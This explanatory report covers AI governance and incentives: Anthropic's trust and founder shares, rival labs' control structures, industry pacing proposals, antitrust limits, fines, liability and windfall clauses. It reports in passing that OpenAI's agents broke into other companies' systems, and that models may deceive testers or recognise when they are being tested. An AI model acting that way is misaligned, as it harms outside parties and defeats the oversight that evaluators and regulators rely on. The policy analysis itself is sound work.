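Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share, called Class T, which cannot earn dividends but elects a majority of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three. They now elect four of seven.

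The trustees cannot cancel a model or dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade their elected directors to do so, or replace those directors with people who would. The trust can therefore change the company's leadership, but perhaps not fast enough to stop a launch planned for next week. Before the listing, some decisions also needed the support of 61% of directors or of a director chosen by investors. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the trust's directors could not have taken those decisions alone. Anthropic had not published the full list of those decisions.

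The majority's independence depends on whom the trustees choose. In April 2026 one of their four directors was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. At the listing she moved to a seat that shareholders elect. The other three included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on the board's safety and risk committee. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees have considerable experience running institutions, but that may not help them recognize when an AI model is deceiving its testers.

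Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic never said publicly how large. Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees would avoid decisions that investors strongly opposed. The kill switch also weakens the trust as a safeguard. Shareholders might hesitate to remove the trustees during an obvious emergency, but the hardest cases will probably be those where a loss of revenue is certain and the danger is still in doubt.

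According to Zvi, the structure in the prospectus lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters, and each employee's votes depend largely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The same kind of alliance defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but staff there had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's have a formal vote. Anthropic's employees may be less tempted by profit if they have already promised to give much of it away. But they and the founders might still overrule the trust if it tried to remove Amodei.

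The trust has used its power to elect directors. It has not publicly removed one or stopped a project.

### The founders' single share

Anthropic's seven co-founders control another special share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more ordinary shares does not reduce this percentage.

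The seven founders decide by majority how to use the share, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote every public shareholder. They can also outvote Dario Amodei, unlike at companies where one founder holds the extra votes. Each founder's ordinary shares add about 1.6% of the votes, so the seven have about 61% if they all agree.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. The special share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or successors remain. While three remain, two people could still direct a majority of the votes.

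After the share expires, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once commonly used such terms to prevent hostile takeovers. The expiry would also make the trust more powerful, since there would no longer be a founders' majority alongside it. If the trust's share also disappeared or passed to someone else, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit.

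As managers, the founders can already stop a dangerous project, and they have delayed some. The special share makes it very hard for shareholders to punish them for doing so. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust might differ from their own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The founders still have a personal interest in the share price. Each kept about 240 million shares, including options and other awards, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If the price fell by $10, each founder's stake would lose about $2.4 billion, roughly $0.5 billion of it from the part not pledged. The pledge weakens the personal motive for profit without removing it, and a founder may also want a high price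 so that the charities receive more.

### Amodei's listing-day pledge

When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to the Hindustan Times. He argued that the money from the listing made it easier to do the right thing.

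He has a point about the money, since Anthropic can now easily afford a single delay. Eleven days later, the company announced that it was postponing its next model, which was also consistent with his promise.

But the pledge did not set a test for whether a model was safe enough, or name anyone who could enforce it. Only nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its previous promise to pause. Investors might sue if they could prove that Amodei had misled them about the company's plans, but a court would struggle to decide whether he had enough "confidence" in a model. The pledge gives critics a clear statement to quote back at him, and it may help employees arguing for a delay.

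### Companies where a parent or founder decides

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable guardians.

| Company | Who could overrule managers to stop a project | Power | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation and its safety committee | Replace directors or veto a release | No public veto, though the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace four of seven directors | Has elected directors but not publicly removed any |
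| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | Ownership | Google kept an early chatbot from the public until after ChatGPT |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than half of the votes | He is also the chief executive |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Extra votes at SpaceX | He is also SpaceX's chief executive |

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, seeking a legal structure that would keep powerful AI out of a single company's control, and that Google had ended the talks. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, held just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025. DeepMind's researchers can advise against a release, but they have no legal power to prevent one.

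Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta but controls the company, so he could hold back a dangerous model for years or release it, whatever other shareholders thought. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. According to the Straits Times, Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue. In that case, founder control protected the company from shareholders who wanted more caution.

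Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, similar to Delaware's version. CNBC reported that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. Musk had called for caution about AI more loudly than almost any other executive. He could act on that caution without anyone else's permission, but nobody at xAI had independent power to make him do so.

### Whether these structures can withstand the money

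Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate AI companies. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reported a similar view from a Harvard governance expert, who thought public control of catastrophic risks was inevitable.

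OpenAI's history is good evidence for their view. The company weakened and then removed the profit cap, gave up the Microsoft clause, and would have given up the non-profit's control if the attorneys general had allowed it. It made most of these changes when it needed money or wanted better terms with an investor. The main exception is the Foundation's power over safety, which became more explicit in 2025 because public officials insisted on it.

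Defenders of founder control say that founders who care about safety need protection from shareholders who do not. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that technology companies commonly give founders extra votes for this kind of protection. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it chose not to build image and video generators, which might have sold well, to keep its compute for research and safety. Under ordinary voting rules, an impatient investor could have tried to replace the directors who made such choices.

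That is a fair argument against giving ordinary shareholders control, but it is less persuasive as a plan for keeping founders careful. They might change their minds, misjudge a risk or come to believe that only they can be trusted with AGI. The trust would then be the main check on them inside the company, and they could overrule it if enough employees backed them.

Extra votes also protect founders only from shareholders. Customers can still switch to a better model, suppliers still expect payment, and staff can still join a rival. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians at one or two companies may do little for the public, because other developers will do the profitable work those companies refuse.

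## Agreements and laws that would change the incentives

A developer loses less by refusing dangerous work if its rivals have to refuse it too. The companies could agree on this among themselves, or governments could require it. Governments could also make each company pay for the harm it causes, and companies could promise in advance to share the profits if they win the race to AGI.

### Proposals to slow down together

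On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools to be ready if a slowdown became necessary; they did not ask for an immediate one. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

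Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
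2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step loses Anthropic few sales, but it does not slow anyone down. The second step would change the commercial incentives, because no company would have to wait while its competitors kept going.

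Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, companies would give up sales but still use their best models to help build better ones, the process that worries Amodei most. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

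Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That is a good argument about faults customers notice, but not about a rare disaster that mostly hurts other people.

Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company accepts evaluators but leaves other pacing measures to the industry as a whole. Anthropic has since delayed one model by at least six weeks, far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

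### Checking that rivals keep their word

A company has little reason to honour an agreement if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing so. Evaluators embedded in each company could inspect the records of what each group of chips was doing, when a training run started and which models the researchers used. They could then tell other companies whether the company had kept the agreement, without revealing how its models worked. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

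Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but Zvi writes that the developers are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Gaps in access matter a great deal for pacing, because a company that hid a fifth of its compute during a three-month pause could still do about 18 days' worth of its normal training.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a way to decide when to stop. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and other developers are told, so that they can pause similar work until adequate safeguards exist. The paper describes four versions:

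- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- They hire the same auditor, and all pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires the tests and the pause.

A shared auditor would make it harder for a company to pass its own model by choosing an easy test. But one company's failure would stop all the others, so they would have a commercial reason to press the auditor for lenient tests.

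### Whether competition law allows it

An agreement between rival AI companies to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two steelmakers agree to produce less, courts condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits.

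The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that opponents could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Uncertainty about how antitrust law applies could discourage even legal cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working together would lead regulators to act against them.

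Much depends on what the companies agree to. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to release a model until it passed a shared test of whether it could help make biological weapons, the agreement would delay only models that failed. A promise to release nothing before July would look much more like the steelmakers' deal. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of shared safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe.

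Companies can also use joint safety standards as a cover for doing less. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhaust systems, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could be tempted to make a similar deal if safeguards were expensive and no developer wanted to be the first to pay for them.

American officials have been more reassuring about AI developers working together on safety than about them agreeing on pace. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask how it would view a specific plan. A 2014 statement from the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allows rivals to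 share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they can agree on release dates or the speed of development.

Their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have been more useful, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 and had not issued one by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could promise in new guidance to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

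Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist Chris Lehane said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

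Lehane may be right about discussions and Amodei about binding limits. Official guidance would not fully protect companies, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If Congress set the pace by law, the companies would not have to agree on it among themselves.

### A legal speed limit

Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November. Under the proposal, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks before they started training a frontier model, used it internally or sold it. Official or government-approved auditors would test models, and regulators could stop training or release if the risk was unacceptable or the safeguards did not match a model's capabilities. Developers would also have to give evaluators the kind of access employees have.

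The most unusual part is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve its successor. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose each model takes 30 days to build with the help of the one before. A company could build about 12 models a year without a wait, but only three with a 90-day wait after each one. If AI then cut the building time to three days, the company could build more than 120 a year without the wait but still fewer than four with it. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing would allow up to 26 a year, however short the building time.

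The wait limits the number of rounds but not how much a model improves in each. Researchers could also keep working with the previous model. If the rule covered only large improvements, a company might divide one into several small steps. Regulators would have to measure capability well enough to notice this, which is difficult when models recognise that they are being tested.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects for a federal AI law. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Another dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can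 exceed in most areas.

### The rules that already exist

The existing rules mostly require developers to manage and disclose risks. None sets a speed limit.

| Rule | Main requirements | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
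| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

Illinois has also passed a law that requires outside audits. Audits could change behaviour more than disclosure does, because a developer that assesses itself has a commercial reason to be lenient. But an auditor that wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, unless the government chooses or licenses it.

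Disclosure laws make it riskier to break a published promise, which may also encourage companies to promise less. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, and he worries that less willing companies could meet a reporting requirement without saying anything useful.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still help the companies trust each other, since each publicly accepted similar controls on the same day. A company that later dropped the controls because they were too expensive would not be fined, but it would risk embarrassment and Trump's displeasure.

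### How large a fine has to be

California's $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, which can be far below current revenue at a fast-growing company.

| Revenue used to calculate the fine | 3% of it | Equivalent in Anthropic's third-quarter sales |
|---|---|---|
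| $4.59 billion, for 2025 | $138 million | About 18 hours |
| $35 billion, for the 12 months to September 2026 | $1.05 billion | Nearly 6 days |
| $50.2 billion, for 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third | $1.5 billion | About 8 days |

Anthropic's revenue was about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, so even the largest of these fines would be about 27% of one month's revenue. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is more than the company gains by breaking the rule. By the earlier rough estimate, a one-month delay costs Anthropic $0.5 billion if no rival releases something better and $2.3 billion if one does. A $1.5 billion fine with a 50% chance of being paid has an expected cost of $0.75 billion, which would deter Anthropic from skipping a month of required testing in the first case but not in the second.

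The comparison does not prove that EU fines are too small. Most of the Act's duties take less than a month, and a company gains little by leaving out a report that a few people could write in a week. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which could cost the company far more than the fine. A public finding of wrongdoing might also frighten business customers and help people sue.

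Larger fines would not help when a company runs every required test and still misjudges a dangerous model, because the company may have broken no rule.

### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent even harms that no regulator has anticipated, although victims usually have to prove the company was at fault. Amodei says that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company that was careless in other ways. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, claiming the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

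Developers disagree about liability rules. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for some very large harms if they published safety reports and did not cause them intentionally or recklessly. Such a rule gives companies a reason to publish the reports but weakens their incentive to take precautions the reports do not cover.

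Insurance could make AI developers pay for risk before anyone is hurt. Suppose an insurer covers up to $10 billion of harm and estimates a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount. It would have to charge at least $100 million a year to cover its expected losses. If better safeguards halved the risk, the premium could fall by $50 million a year, and the developer would save money as long as the safeguards cost less than that. The insurer would also want to inspect the safeguards.

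Anthropic told investors that it may be unable to insure itself adequately against claims over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. They also prefer many small, unrelated risks, but one faulty model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. American nuclear plants partly solve this problem with a shared fund that provides about $16 billion after an accident, but that would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster.

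The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use smaller accidents to charge companies for the disasters they risked. Suppose a practice has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.001% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is also $100 million. No company could pay for the disaster itself, so a court would add its expected cost to the bill for the accident:

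$100 million ÷ 1% = $10 billion

The company would then pay $10.1 billion if the accident happened. Before the accident, its expected bill would be $101 million, which equals the expected harm from the accident and the disaster combined. The 0.001% figure would be hard to establish, and lawyers would argue about it for years. The method also fails if the disaster comes before any smaller accident, or if the $10.1 billion bill would bankrupt the company.

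### Making the prize smaller

A Windfall Clause would make winning the race to AGI less valuable. Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. For example, a company might promise 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the company made $2 trillion, it would give away $160 billion. The promise has a low expected cost if made early, when nobody knows which company will win.

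Armstrong's model shows how this could affect safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. Suppose a clause takes a quarter of the winner's payoff and the companies place no value on the good the money does. The follower now gains by overtaking only if:

0.75 × (s − 0.2) > 0.5 × s

This is true when s is above 0.6. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.6 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%.

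*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that, in a wide range of cases, companies would benefit from joining, and that they would join more often when the race was more dangerous. But a clause has to take a large share of profit to have much effect, and the $160 billion in the example is only 8% of the company's profit. A clause would also do nothing about today's competition for customers, since no AI developer is close to the threshold, and it would not satisfy someone who wants to win for the sake of power. No frontier developer is known to have adopted one. OpenAI had a similar cap on investors' returns but removed it when it wanted more capital.

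### Who pays to influence the rules

AI companies and investors spend heavily on politics. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though that total also covers social media and its other business. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million.

Election spending was much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. Early on, the committee targeted Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more AI safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections.

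These sums are small compared with what regulation could cost. Even $125 million is less than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a company expecting a rule to delay its sales by a week could afford to spend far more. But money does not guarantee a result, and Stanton reports that voters in November's elections showed they were unhappy about AI.

Companies can also support regulation out of self-interest. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits, that would be 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The Indian Express reported that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Karpf (2026)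 accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

Whom a rule favours depends on its details. California imposes its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects start-ups from the audit problem. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would help followers, because they could catch up while the leaders waited. A limit that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' advantage. Critics are right to look for self-interest, but Anthropic could lose a great deal under a frontier-only limit.

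### Lost benefits and the lead over China

Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people by more than about 0.125 percentage points (10 million ÷ 8 billion). For a disaster that killed 80 million, the reduction would have to be more than 12.5 points. The case for delay therefore depends on how bad the disaster could be and on whether researchers use the time well. Existing models would stay on sale, so people would keep the benefits they already have.

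The other common objection is that China would take the lead. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by about four months on average. If American developers stood still for six months while Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Chinese developers could end up about two months ahead.

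That calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since followers would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. But they would not stop, and a Chinese company that took the lead would not be bound by American rules.

Amodei shares the worry, and it is one reason he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes slowing China's progress as well, by tightening controls on exports of advanced chips. If the controls lengthened the American lead from four months to ten, American companies could spend six months on safety and still have the lead they started with. Zvi thinks the United States has a larger margin than Amodei believes. He also points out that the China argument counts against an American pause only if China doesn't join it.

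China's state-run Global Times responded to Amodei's version by accusing him of trying to preserve American dominance through technological barriers and to exclude China from governing AI. Export controls give American companies time to slow down, but they also make that accusation easier to believe, which could make a joint agreement harder to reach. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It would help them respond to an accident, but neither could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.
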